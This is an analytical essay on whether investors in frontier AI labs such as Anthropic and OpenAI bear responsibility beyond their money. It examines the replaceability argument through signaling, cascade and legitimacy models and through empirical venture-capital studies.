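# What Prestigious Investors Give AI Labs Besides Money: Endorsement, Follow-on Capital and Political Cover

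## The replaceability defense and what it may leave out

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, run largely on outside money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), citing the investment database PitchBook, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude and is preparing to go public, has raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230. Facebook, by comparison, raised $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012.

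Some people think this technology dangerous and ask investors why they pay for it. A common answer is that the lab would have found the money anyway. This is the replaceability defense: the claim that an investor bears little or no responsibility because another investor would have supplied the same money. In steps:

1. An investor answers only for the difference the investment makes, compared with what would have happened without it.
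2. Had this investor declined, someone else would have supplied the same sum on much the same terms.
3. Money is all that an investor contributes.
4. So the investment made little or no difference, and the investor bears little or no responsibility for what the lab does with it.

People who make the argument tend to leave out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If a respected backer also brings the lab attention, recruits or friends in government, an unknown investor who put in the same amount would replace only part of what the backer gave.

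The replaceability defense comes from debates about careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the runner-up would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, Sophie may do no harm by working as an engineer for a petrochemical company, since another engineer would have caused at least as much pollution. MacAskill's comparison counts everything a person does in the job, so for an investor it would have to count everything the investor brings, not just the money, which seems especially easy to replace because one dollar does the same work as the next. MacAskill also treats making a difference as one moral consideration among others, including harm to victims and the worker's own integrity, and considers what a person has most altruistic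 reason to do, not what anyone is obliged to do. An investor who claims to have no responsibility because they make no difference is therefore adding a moral claim of their own.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, holds a more ambitious version of the defense. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that the aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". He led Anthropic's first large round, of $124 million, and argued for putting a trusted AI safety researcher on its board. This version is hard to reconcile with the third premise. If money from investors who care is better than money from those who don't, then investors contribute more than cash, and anything harmful they add counts along with anything helpful.

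The second premise is also more plausible in some markets than in others, and it is most plausible for listed shares. Carpendale, reviewing the effects of divestment, explains that when one person declines to buy a stock in an efficient market, the stock becomes a bargain and somebody else buys it. *ashl's shortform* describes and disputes a related defense by small shareholders in Google, Microsoft and Meta, who argue that these companies have enough cash to build all the AI they want, so supporting their share price changes nothing. Carpendale expects stronger direct effects in less efficient markets such as angel investing, where individuals back very young companies. Anthropic's early history fits that expectation. Anjney Midha, one of its investors, says that more than 20 venture firms turned the company down, an account The Philadelphia Inquirer repeats. Midha is an interested party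 recalling events, and twenty refusals do not prove that another firm would have refused, but they do make it hard to take a replacement for granted.

Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than filling a quota, so one more recruit displaces nobody. Similarly, if a lab accepted all the money on offer at a given price, one more investor would displace nobody.

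### How a funding round works, and who takes part

The glossary of the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a funding round roughly as a company raising money from a group of investors within a set period and on the same or similar terms. Rounds after the initial seed round are called Series A, Series B and so on. Typically one investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms, and the others then decide whether to join.

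The share price implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation leaves out the new cash, and the post-money valuation includes it. In the SEC's example, an investor puts $250,000 into a company valued at $1 million. The investor gets 20% of the company if that valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

Anthropic's Series G round, announced in February 2026, is a large-scale example. The company raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the round's investors together bought just under 8% of it (Anthropic, 2026). Two investors led the round, five more co-led it, and the announcement names another 30 as significant participants, besides Microsoft and Nvidia. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) had reported an expected total of more than $20 billion. The round may have grown to meet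 demand, as Kuhn's point would suggest, though part of the $30 billion was money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised.

The investors on such a list carry different kinds of prestige. Venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund have a reputation for picking winners. Sovereign funds have a lot of money and the backing of the governments that own them. Singapore's GIC was one of the two lead investors, and the Qatar Investment Authority also took part. Strategic partners own a stake in the lab and also do business with it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and have large contracts to supply them with cloud computing or chips. Philanthropists like Tallinn get their standing from their known worry about AI risk. Anthropic's first investors were people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the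 most good.

### Four contributions besides money

A backer can give other investors information about a lab if it has seen the lab's accounts, questioned its staff and staked its reputation on its judgment. Economists call this certification. It most influences investors who cannot judge the technology themselves. Good evidence for it would be that money arrives faster, or in larger amounts, once the backer's name is public than it does for a similar company without such a backer. A fair comparison is hard to make because skilled investors choose promising companies, and later investors may be responding to that promise rather than to the backer. In the Series G announcement, a GIC executive calls Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". Other investors probably learned little from that praise, since Anthropic was already reporting sales at a rate of $14 billion a year. Certification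 should matter most when a lab has no sales.

A lead investor also sets a price that negotiators in the next round start from, as do employees weighing an offer of stock and buyers of second-hand shares. Any lead investor does this, but a prestigious one might make people trust the price more. Comparing later prices for companies with similar businesses but different lead investors in earlier rounds would test this. It would help to separate out returning investors, since GIC (2026) describes its lead role in Series G as building on a significant investment in the previous round, so part of the later price reflects a judgment the same fund had already made.

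The anchor can also be too high. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017), Gornall and Strebulaev modeled 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that those valuations averaged 48% above fair value. A post-money valuation prices every share like the newest ones, which often carry better rights, such as a claim to be paid first if someone buys the company. A later investor who relies on that figure therefore starts from an inflated valuation.

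Legitimacy, the general belief that a company and its work are proper and acceptable, matters to people who will never buy a share, such as researchers choosing an employer, journalists, customers and voters. The best evidence that investors confer it would be job candidates accepting offers more often, or for less pay, when they learn who the backers are, or members of the public judging the same lab differently when told it has different backers. Some potential investors think the effect is real. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, declined to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid signaling approval. Dai and Tallinn later disagreed about that choice.

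OpenAI's founders also considered how their funding would look to others. In a November 2015 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Elon Musk, a co-founder and the best-known donor, wanted the launch announcement to make the public "root for us", with a longer version for recruiting. He also wanted it to name a commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. In another message two weeks later, he told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The nonprofit went on to receive less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). The announced sum therefore served in large part as a signal, or at least Musk intended it to, but the emails don't establish whether researchers joined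 because of it.

A court might have put a value on such a contribution. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that he contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", plus reputation, ideas and other things without a price. Musk's damages expert put the whole contribution at 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value, worth up to $109.43 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). That estimate comes from a witness for the side seeking damages, and it covers Musk's work as a co-founder as well as the value of his name as a donor. The jury never weighed the estimate because it found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reports.

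The last contribution, political cover, is the protection from regulation, prosecution or criticism that a lab gains from the standing of its backers. It influences how legislators, regulators, prosecutors and foreign governments treat the lab. It is the hardest contribution to prove, though the easiest to suspect. A sovereign fund's shareholding shows only that a state has a financial interest in the lab. Proving cover would require a decision that favored the lab, along with documents, testimony or at least timing that links the decision to the backer rather than to the lab's own lobbying or its usefulness to the government.

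### When the name is replaceable too

Even if all four effects are real and large, the defense could still succeed, because another investor's name might have had the same effects. An investor's endorsement effect is the change in how others treat the company because of who invested, apart from the money. The defense depends on the net endorsement effect, which is the investor's endorsement effect minus that of whoever would have invested instead. This is the same subtraction as in Sophie's case, applied to endorsement effects instead of lives saved.

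In a hypothetical funding round, two venture firms of equal standing are each ready to lead with $100 million, and either name would draw another $400 million from other investors. If one firm declines, the other leads and the lab still raises $500 million, so the first firm's decision has no net effect on the total. Now suppose the only alternative to a famous firm is a little-known family office, also with $100 million, whose name would draw only $100 million more. The lab would raise $500 million with the famous firm and $200 million without it. The family office could fully replace the firm's own money, but the firm's decision would still change the total by $300 million. If the family office took the lead and thereby shut out the famous firm, its investment would leave the lab $300 million worse off.

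An investor's prestige also depends on the audience. A philanthropist known for worrying about AI risk might reassure safety researchers and mean nothing to a pension fund, while a big venture firm might do the opposite. Replacing one with the other changes whom the lab can win over, even if both attract the same amount of money.

It is also easy to pick the wrong replacement. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticizes the simple comparison between a worker and a stand-in because the stand-in would otherwise have been doing something else, so one decision sets off a chain of replacements. Suppose two equally famous firms both want to join a funding round and one drops out. The other was going to invest anyway, so the vacant place goes to an investor who would otherwise have missed out and is probably less famous. The lab can therefore lose prestige even though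 the two obvious candidates were equally prestigious. Losing one well-known investor matters little to a lab that has dozens, however, which is a reason to expect larger net effects in a lab's early rounds than in its late ones.

### More money for AI, or money moved between labs

Todd's chain also matters for the money. If investor A puts $100 million into lab X, and investor B would have put in the same amount had A declined, X gets $100 million either way. The effect on total AI funding depends on where each investor's money goes when it does not go to X.

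| Where A's money would otherwise go | Where B's money would otherwise go | Effect of A's investment on lab X | Effect on all AI labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside AI | Outside AI | None | None |
| Outside AI | Rival lab Y | None | $100 million more |
| Rival lab Y | Outside AI | None | $100 million less |
| Rival lab Y | Rival lab Y | None | None |

So an investor can be right that lab X would have raised the money anyway and still add $100 million to the field by freeing B to fund a rival. Similarly, a famous name behind one lab may draw followers away from its competitors, or it may persuade people who had stayed out of AI that the industry as a whole is sound.

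Investors used to avoid backing direct competitors, so it would have been natural to assume that money put into one lab was money kept from another. That custom has largely disappeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer counts at least 95 investors that now hold stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a WIRED analysis reported by NDTV puts the overlap at almost 42% of OpenAI's investors. Overlap alone does not show that total funding grew, since a fund with a fixed budget may have given one lab less in order to back the other. Better evidence of growth comes from investors that raised additional money. Menlo Ventures gathered many small investors into a $750 million vehicle in 2024 to put more into Anthropic, and Sound Ventures raised a new AI fund soon after backing both labs. Some of that money might have reached AI anyway, but it was not simply taken from a rival lab's round.

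An investor who wants the most careful lab to win will care more about movement between labs, while one who thinks the whole field is going too fast will care more about the total. Tallinn had both concerns when he backed Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety but that "this is proliferation", meaning that one more competitor might speed everyone up.

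## Models of when one investor's choice moves others

A famous venture firm might draw more money into a funding round than a little-known family office for several reasons. Other investors may think the firm knows something they don't. They may just want to be sure that enough money will come in, or they may care how it looks to do business with the lab. Researchers have modeled each of these mechanisms, mostly to study job applicants, share offerings and currency crises. Each mechanism requires different conditions for an endorsement to work.

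### What makes an endorsement believable

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) starts with an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see their education, but education separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise everyone would get the same amount of education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

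In Spence's numerical example, weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2. An amount of education y costs a weak worker y and a strong worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying then raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs a weak worker y*, so weak workers won't qualify if y* is above 1. It costs a strong worker half of y*, so strong workers will qualify if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

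An investor's backing could work the same way. A bad lab can announce that its research is promising as easily as a good one can, but it would have more trouble convincing a skeptical investor. The investor's backing could therefore raise other people's opinion of the lab, even if the investor never gave it advice or introduced it to anyone.

Signaling also leaves the weak workers in Spence's example worse off. If half the workers were strong and the employer could not see education, everyone would earn the average, 1.5. With the signal, weak workers earn 1. Similarly, if investors start to treat a famous backer as the mark of a good lab, they will think less of labs without one.

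Job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, and Spence explains that the cost of the signal takes its place. Banks and venture firms return to the market often enough to build one, and theories of certification depend on that reputation. *Capital Raising, Underwriting and the Certification Hypothesis* (Booth and Smith, 1986) argues that when underwriters, the investment banks that sell a company's new securities, invest in their own reputations, that investment works like a bond backing the price. *Investment Banking, Reputation, and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Beatty and Ritter, 1986) likewise argues that a bank that cheats on pricing loses business. Booth and Smith add that a company can sell its securities at a discount instead of having them certified. So a lab without a respected backer may still be able to raise money, but it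 may have to give up more of the company for the same amount.

Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, list three tests that an endorser has to pass before outsiders should believe the endorsement:

1. The endorser has a reputation that it would lose by vouching for an overpriced company.
2. That reputation is worth more than the most the endorser could gain from one false endorsement.
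3. The endorsement is costly for the company to get, and more costly the more outsiders have to take on trust.

Megginson and Weiss argue that venture capitalists pass all three tests. Established firms take one company after another to the stock market, typically fund less than 1% of the proposals they receive, and demand high returns. They also keep their shares after a company goes public, giving up the chance to profit from a price they know is too high. Megginson and Weiss expect certification to appeal most to young, fast-growing companies that do a lot of research, which fits an AI lab in its first years.

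The second test gets harder to pass as a lab grows. An early backer whose stake in one lab has become worth more than the rest of its portfolio could gain more from an inflated price than its reputation is worth. Its praise should then count for less, though investing new money at the inflated price would still be evidence that it believes in the lab. Strategic partners can have a different reason to back a lab they privately think is overpriced. A chip maker, for example, may get part of its investment back through chip orders.

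An endorser can certify only what it is good at judging. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others. Investment from a venture firm with a long record of picking profitable companies is good evidence that a lab will make money but poor evidence that the lab is careful.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an endorsement should count. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1:1 means that a lab is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how often it turns up among labs that succeed, divided by how often it turns up among labs that fail.

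Suppose an investor, the follower, starts with 1:1 odds that a lab will succeed and will invest only if success is more likely than not. The follower looks into the lab and forms an unfavorable impression, which economists call a private signal. Such impressions are right 60% of the time, so good labs make a bad impression 40% of the time and bad labs 60% of the time. The odds of success therefore fall to 40:60, or 0.67:1, and on that evidence alone the follower declines.

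Now a lead investor whose judgment is right 80% of the time decides to invest. Such a lead backs 80% of good labs and 20% of bad ones, so its decision multiplies the odds of success by 4. The follower's odds become 4 × 2/3 = 2.67:1, a 73% chance, and the follower invests despite the bad impression. An ordinary lead, right 60% of the time, would have multiplied the odds by only 1.5, bringing them to 1:1 and leaving the follower indifferent.

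| The lead | Odds before any evidence | Lead multiplies odds by | Odds after the follower's bad impression | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 1:1 | – | 0.67:1 | Declines |
| Ordinary, right 60% of the time | 1:1 | 1.5 | 1:1 | Indifferent |
| Respected, right 80% of the time | 1:1 | 4 | 2.67:1 | Invests |
| Backs 95% of good labs and 85% of bad ones | 1:1 | 1.12 | 0.75:1 | Declines |
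| No lead | 9:1 | – | 6:1 | Invests |
| Respected, right 80% of the time | 9:1 | 4 | 24:1 | Invests |

Compared with the ordinary lead, the respected lead has a net endorsement effect: it makes the follower sure to invest.

A follower might start at odds of 9:1 for a lab with large and growing sales. That follower invests even without a lead, and a respected lead only raises the follower's estimate of the lab's chances from 86% to 96%. A follower who starts at 1:9 declines even after a respected lead invests. Endorsement changes decisions between these extremes, when other investors know little about the lab and could decide either way. It also matters less when the follower is an expert. If the follower's bad impression were right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the odds after the respected lead invested would be 0.44:1, and the follower would act on that impression instead of following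 the lead.

Other investors learn little about a lab from the backing of someone who invests in nearly every lab, however famous that person is. The multiplier depends on how many times more often the investor backs good labs than bad ones. A firm that invests in 4% of good labs and 1% of bad ones has the same multiplier, 4, as the lead who is right 80% of the time.

When that very selective firm turns a lab down, the odds that the lab is good fall by only 3%, because the firm turns almost everyone down. Even twenty such refusals, if the firms decided independently, would only cut the odds roughly in half, so the more than 20 venture firms that reportedly rejected Anthropic need not have done much harm to how others saw it. But a refusal by the investor who backs 95% of good labs and 85% of bad ones cuts the odds to a third, enough to put off a follower with a favorable impression. A selective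 investor that declines therefore withholds a valuable endorsement but does little further damage, while an indiscriminate one does more damage by refusing than it would have done good by investing.

All of this assumes that the lead investor knows something the follower doesn't. If both have read the same test results and sales figures, a follower who multiplies the odds by 4 counts that evidence twice. Shared evidence can also lead several investors to back a lab in the same month without influencing one another. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026), a study of stock traders, distinguishes between herding in which people draw conclusions from others' choices and herding in which they merely respond to the same public news.

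### Cascades

One investor's endorsement can bring in many others. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favor B, but the person whose hint favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a hint for A, which cancels their own hint for B, so they rely on the 51% chance and also choose A. That choice gives the third person no new information, so they are in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up at A, though their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

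In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as a situation where it is best to copy the people who chose earlier, regardless of one's own information. They call people with better information than the rest "fashion leaders", and show that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that person.

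The respected lead in the worked example is such a leader. Once it has invested, every follower whose impressions are right 60% of the time should invest too, whether their own impression is good or bad. Since they would have invested either way, nobody learns anything from their decision. The odds stay at 4:1 whether three followers join or a hundred. A list of a hundred investors may therefore contain only one favorable judgment, and there is still a one in five chance that the lab is bad. If the hundred followers had instead pooled their impressions and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 97% of the time.

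A leader who is only slightly better than the rest makes the outcome worse. The formula in the 1992 paper gives a long line of investors, each right 60% of the time and with no leader, about a 63% chance of settling on the correct choice. If the first investor is right 61% of the time and everyone knows it, the others copy that investor at once, and the whole line is right only 61% of the time. A leader who is right 80% of the time raises that figure to 80%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a famous investor deserves the fame, because followers act on what they believe about the lead's judgment and may find out the truth only years later.

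Cascades are fragile because they contain little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public news can break even a long cascade, including news slightly less reliable than one person's private signal. A cascade is harder to break when a respected investor leads it. In the worked example, it takes three independent pieces of bad public news, each right 60% of the time, before followers begin to act on their own impressions again. A lab with a well-regarded backer could therefore keep raising money through some bad news that would have stopped a lab whose investors were all copying someone without that reputation.

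Real funding rounds probably don't produce cascades this complete. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, explains that cascades usually depend on people having only a few options. If investors can choose any amount, an investor with doubts puts in a bit less, and others can learn from that. Funding rounds are somewhere in the middle. The lead has already negotiated the price, so the other investors face something close to a yes-or-no decision, but they can still vary the size of their checks, and others can learn from the amounts if they can see them.

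People may also follow a leader they don't believe. Banerjee contrasts the restaurant story with a model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which decision-makers want to convince someone else that they are right. This fits venture capitalists, who mostly invest other people's money. A fund manager who loses money on a lab alongside a famous firm can explain the loss more easily than one who backed the lab alone. This kind of herding requires the famous firm to have a reputation but not to know anything about the lab.

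Prestige can also spread through relationships between investors. *Understanding Venture Capital Syndication in Information Technology Sectors* (2026) hypothesizes that two investors who have never worked together, but who have each vetted the same third investor, can rely on that investor's "implicit endorsement" when deciding whether to trust each other. A well-connected lead investor might therefore bring in others who know little about the lab but trust their co-investors.

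### When the next investor only needs company

In the cascade models, an investment's payoff doesn't depend on how many others invest. That is unrealistic for frontier AI, because a lab that cannot raise its next round may have to stop before its research pays off. Investors therefore have reason to care about each other's plans even if they all agree about the technology.

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) studies this kind of problem in currency markets. Traders decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a central bank is defending. Each trader who attacks pays a cost t and receives 1 if the defense fails. The defense fails if the attackers control a large enough share of the money in the market. The share they need depends on the state of the economy, and each trader has a separate, slightly noisy estimate of that state. One large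 trader, representing a financier such as George Soros, controls a share λ of the money, and many small traders control the rest.

The same mathematics also applies to a lab that needs a certain share of the available capital to succeed. Suppose t is 0.4, so an investor risks 0.4 for a payoff of 1. If all the investors are small and their estimates are very precise, labs that need up to 1 − t, or 60%, of the capital will get it. A lab that needs 70% would succeed if every investor joined, but it fails because no investor can count on the others.

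In the next case, one large investor holds half of the capital (λ = 0.5) and the total is unchanged. The table shows the most money a lab could need and still be fully funded, as a share of the available capital.

| The large investor | Others cannot see its choice | Others see it join | Others see it stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better informed than the others | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Much worse informed than the others | 67% | 80% | 30% |

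An investor who knows much less than the rest still raises the limit from 60% to 67%, because its size leaves the others with less coordinating to do. Corsetti and colleagues also simulated a large trader whose information was exactly as good as everyone else's, and its presence again made a successful attack more likely. But if the badly informed investor held only 30% of the capital and nobody could see its choice, the limit would stay at 60%.

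Visibility makes a much bigger difference. If the large investor is much better informed and moves first in public, the others copy it completely, and its size no longer matters. If it is badly informed but visible, its choice moves the limit between 30% and 80%. Lead investors usually commit before the others decide, so the visible columns are the better guide to a funding round.

This only partly supports the replaceability defense. Any other investor with the same amount to spend would produce the part of the effect that comes from size. Fundraising experiments with lead donors try to separate that part from the information in the lead's choice. The replacement has to be a single investor, however, because in the model a large crowd of small investors funds fewer labs than one big investor and a smaller crowd with the same total capital. So even if nobody cares who the investors are, "someone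 else would have supplied the same sum" is not quite enough for the defense.

The analogy is imperfect because investors can sometimes make their commitments conditional on a round reaching its target, which removes much of the risk of being left alone in that round, though not in the next one. Corsetti and colleagues describe the evidence from real currency crises as controversial. They cite an International Monetary Fund study which found that hedge funds followed other investors in Asia in 1997 rather than leading them.

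### How a famous backer can keep others out

So far, one investor's money has mostly attracted more from others, which economists call crowding in. The reverse, crowding out, can happen even when the endorsement is convincing.

The price is the most obvious cause. In the 1992 cascade model, a good investment is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and everyone pays 0.5. At that price, the follower with the bad impression joins after a respected lead invests, because the investment has a 73% chance of being good and is therefore worth 0.73. If the lab uses the lead's name to raise the price to 0.75, the same follower declines. The lab could keep the follower by charging up to 0.73, which is about 45% more than the 0.50 the follower would pay after an ordinary lead. So an endorsement can raise the valuation without adding investors, and anyone who only counted investors would miss the effect.

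Popularity can also make an investment less attractive. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes settings in which each person who adopts something lowers the payoff for the next, until somebody declines despite the earlier adoptions. Investors who see a lot of money go into rival labs might reasonably conclude that the labs will have to compete for customers and that it is too late to invest. There may also be too little room for other investors. If a lab wants only $100 million and a famous firm invests $80 million, others can put in at most $20 million, however impressed they are.

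A large investor's effect on others also depends on its other holdings. Corsetti and colleagues assume that their large trader profits from a successful attack on a currency. They expect that a large trader who held a lot of that currency and preferred no attack would make one less likely. By analogy, a large shareholder that also sells a competing product might make other investors more cautious about a lab, because they cannot be sure that the shareholder wants the lab to grow.

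### Legitimacy is more than good news about profits

The models so far describe people deciding whether to put in money, but legitimacy also works on people who never will. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of research on organizations, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy according to what they rest on:

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A mayor may support a lab because its investors have promised to build a data center in town.
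- Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organization is and does. A researcher may be more willing to join a lab because a philanthropist known for caring about AI risk has backed it.
- Cognitive legitimacy rests on the organization being easy to understand and taken for granted. People may stop asking whether private companies should be building such systems at all once pension funds and household-name banks hold shares in them.

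Only the first overlaps much with the models above, since the mayor could be updating a forecast about jobs much as the follower updates a forecast about returns. Moral approval is different because someone can be certain that a lab will be very profitable and still think it should not exist, and more evidence about its profits would not bear on that view. Cognitive legitimacy fits Bayes' rule even less, because the rule describes how people revise their answer to a question, and here people have stopped asking the question.

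If a lab published complete and trustworthy accounts, people would learn little more about its likely returns from a new backer's name. Anyone who still judged the lab differently because of that name would be responding to something other than information about returns.

An investor that backs several rival labs can also add legitimacy while providing little certification. MGX of Abu Dhabi, for example, has stakes in three rival labs, so its backing gives other investors little help in choosing among them. It may still make the whole industry look more normal, and this effect could grow with the number of labs it backs. The investments also carry financial information about the industry, because a fund that could have stayed out of AI but bought into several labs has shown that it expects someone in the industry to make money.

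A backer's reputation can also hurt a lab's legitimacy. An investment by an authoritarian government's sovereign fund might reassure suppliers that the lab can pay its bills for years, but also lead some of its researchers to leave.

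## Studies of start-ups and listed companies with prominent backers

Like young AI labs, young biotechnology companies spend heavily for years before they have anything to sell, and few outsiders can judge their science. A prominent backer's name, if it matters at all, should matter for companies like these. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, studied whether venture-backed biotechnology companies did better when they had prominent partners. The partners were organizations that had formed an alliance with the young company, for example to develop or market a drug, or had bought a stake in it.

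Companies with prominent partners went public sooner and at higher valuations. Chicago Booth, the business school where Stuart then taught, described the research in *Building a Name*, which puts the sample at 301 firms and gives two of them as examples. Invitron, which was partly owned by Monsanto, went public when it was less than three years old. The researchers' model predicts that the link to Monsanto raised Invitron's market value by 91%. Cytogen had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, but was six years old when it went public, and its predicted gain was less than 1%.

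The contrast between the two companies is more informative than the exact figures, because nobody observed what either would have been worth alone, and 91% is a prediction for one very young firm. The contrast fits the Bayesian example, in which an endorsement changes decisions only when other investors know little. A big drug company also gives a start-up practical help, since it knows how to get a drug past regulators and has people to sell it. If that help explained the whole benefit, a six-year-old company should still have gained something from it. Stuart and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from a transfer of status. But a very young company may also need more practical help than an older one, so the age pattern doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from status.

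Chicago Booth also describes one endorsement leading to another. Companies with well-known corporate shareholders were more likely to have prominent alliance partners and to hire prestigious investment banks. But the best companies may instead have attracted all three on their merits.

### Venture capital and the cost of going public

Megginson and Weiss, who set out the three tests for a believable endorser, also tried to measure what an endorsement is worth. When a company first sells shares to the public, the price usually rises on the first day of trading, so the company could have charged more. Buyers want that discount partly because they fear the company is hiding something, so a convincing endorser should make it smaller. Megginson and Weiss compared 320 US companies with venture capital that went public between 1983 and 1987 with 320 companies without it, matching each pair by industry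 and, as closely as possible, by size of offering.

| | With venture capital | Without venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-day price rise | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Median first-day price rise | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Underwriters' fee, as a share of the offer price | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Legal, auditing and other costs, as a share of the offer price | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| What the company kept, as a share of the shares' first-day value | 84% | 80% |

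For every $100 million of shares, valued at the end of the first day of trading, companies with venture capital kept about $84 million and companies without it kept about $80 million. The companies with venture capital were also younger, at 8.6 years on average against 12.2, and big institutional investors soon held 42.3% of their offerings, against 22.2% for the others.

The median first-day rise was only about one percentage point smaller for companies with venture capital, a much narrower gap than the one between the averages. Much of the remaining difference in the averages comes from a minority of unbacked companies with very large rises. The result also depends on the comparison group. When Megginson and Weiss used all 991 unbacked offerings above a minimum size and price, the average first-day rise was 7.6%, which was not statistically different from the 7.1% for backed companies.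 They reasonably prefer the matched pairs, because about half of the 991 companies were in industries where venture capitalists hadn't invested. But they admit that they can't tell whether the unbacked companies had never needed venture capital or had asked for it and been turned down. If many had been turned down, they may have been worse companies.

Ljungqvist, in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists*, raises a different objection. A founder who sells many shares too cheaply loses more than one who sells only a few, and so has more reason to bargain over the price. Two companies' first-day rises can therefore differ because one's owners cared more about the price, regardless of who had endorsed the companies. Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Ljungqvist measured how much wealth founders lost and found that venture capital made no difference to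 it.

The case for certification in share offerings is therefore weak. Even a strong case would show only that having a venture investor is better than having none, whereas the replaceability defense is about having one investor instead of another.

### What founders give up for a reputable investor

A better test would look at start-ups that could choose between investors. For *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, Hsu (2004) surveyed about 300 young companies connected with an entrepreneurship course at MIT. Of the 149 that answered, 51 had received more than one offer in their first round of professional funding, 148 in total. Hsu compared offers made to the same company, so a tendency for reputable investors to meet better companies would not skew the comparison.

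Hsu counted investors as reputable if they had made more investments in the start-up's industry than the median investor in the sample. Reputable investors' offers were about three times as likely to be accepted, although they valued the same start-up 10 to 14% lower. Suppose an ordinary investor offers $5 million at a pre-money valuation of $20 million, which would buy 20% of the company. A reputable investor who values the company 14% lower, at $17.2 million, would get 22.5% for the same $5 million. Hsu's results suggest that many founders would give up the extra 2.5% of the company.

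Only 43% of the 51 companies took the offer with the highest valuation. Among the rest, the highest valuation offered was on average a third above the one they accepted.

These start-ups come close to a direct test of the replaceability defense. Each had another investor ready to put in money, so the defense's second premise was almost literally true of them. Most founders still accepted a lower price to get the investor they wanted, so they evidently believed that investors contribute more than money. The other 98 companies also raise a doubt about the second premise. Each had received only one offer, even though most of these offers came in the late 1990s, which Hsu describes as a period of "money chasing deals". Some may have stopped looking once they had an offer, but not all of them had another investor available.

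It is less clear what the founders were paying for. They also preferred investors they rated highly for help with recruiting or for contacts with customers and investment banks, and Hsu can't separate the value of that help from the value of the investor's name. Hsu also didn't see the other terms of most offers, so a low valuation may sometimes have come with terms that favored the founders. When Hsu measured reputation by how often an investor had raised new funds, rather than by its deals in the industry, the discount disappeared and the founders' preference became weaker. They may therefore have been paying more for knowledge of their industry than for prestige.

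The discount also complicates the idea that a prestigious lead investor sets a higher price for later investors to build on. The lead may insist on a lower valuation in return for its reputation, and the company would then start from a lower price than an unknown investor would have set. The company gains overall only if the investor's name, its help or both bring in more than the discount costs.

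### Picking good companies or making them

Among the offers that founders accepted, Hsu found that more experienced investors seemed to pay higher prices for start-ups. But when Hsu compared rival offers to the same company, the more experienced investors offered lower prices. The first comparison hid this discount because experienced investors had ended up with more valuable companies.

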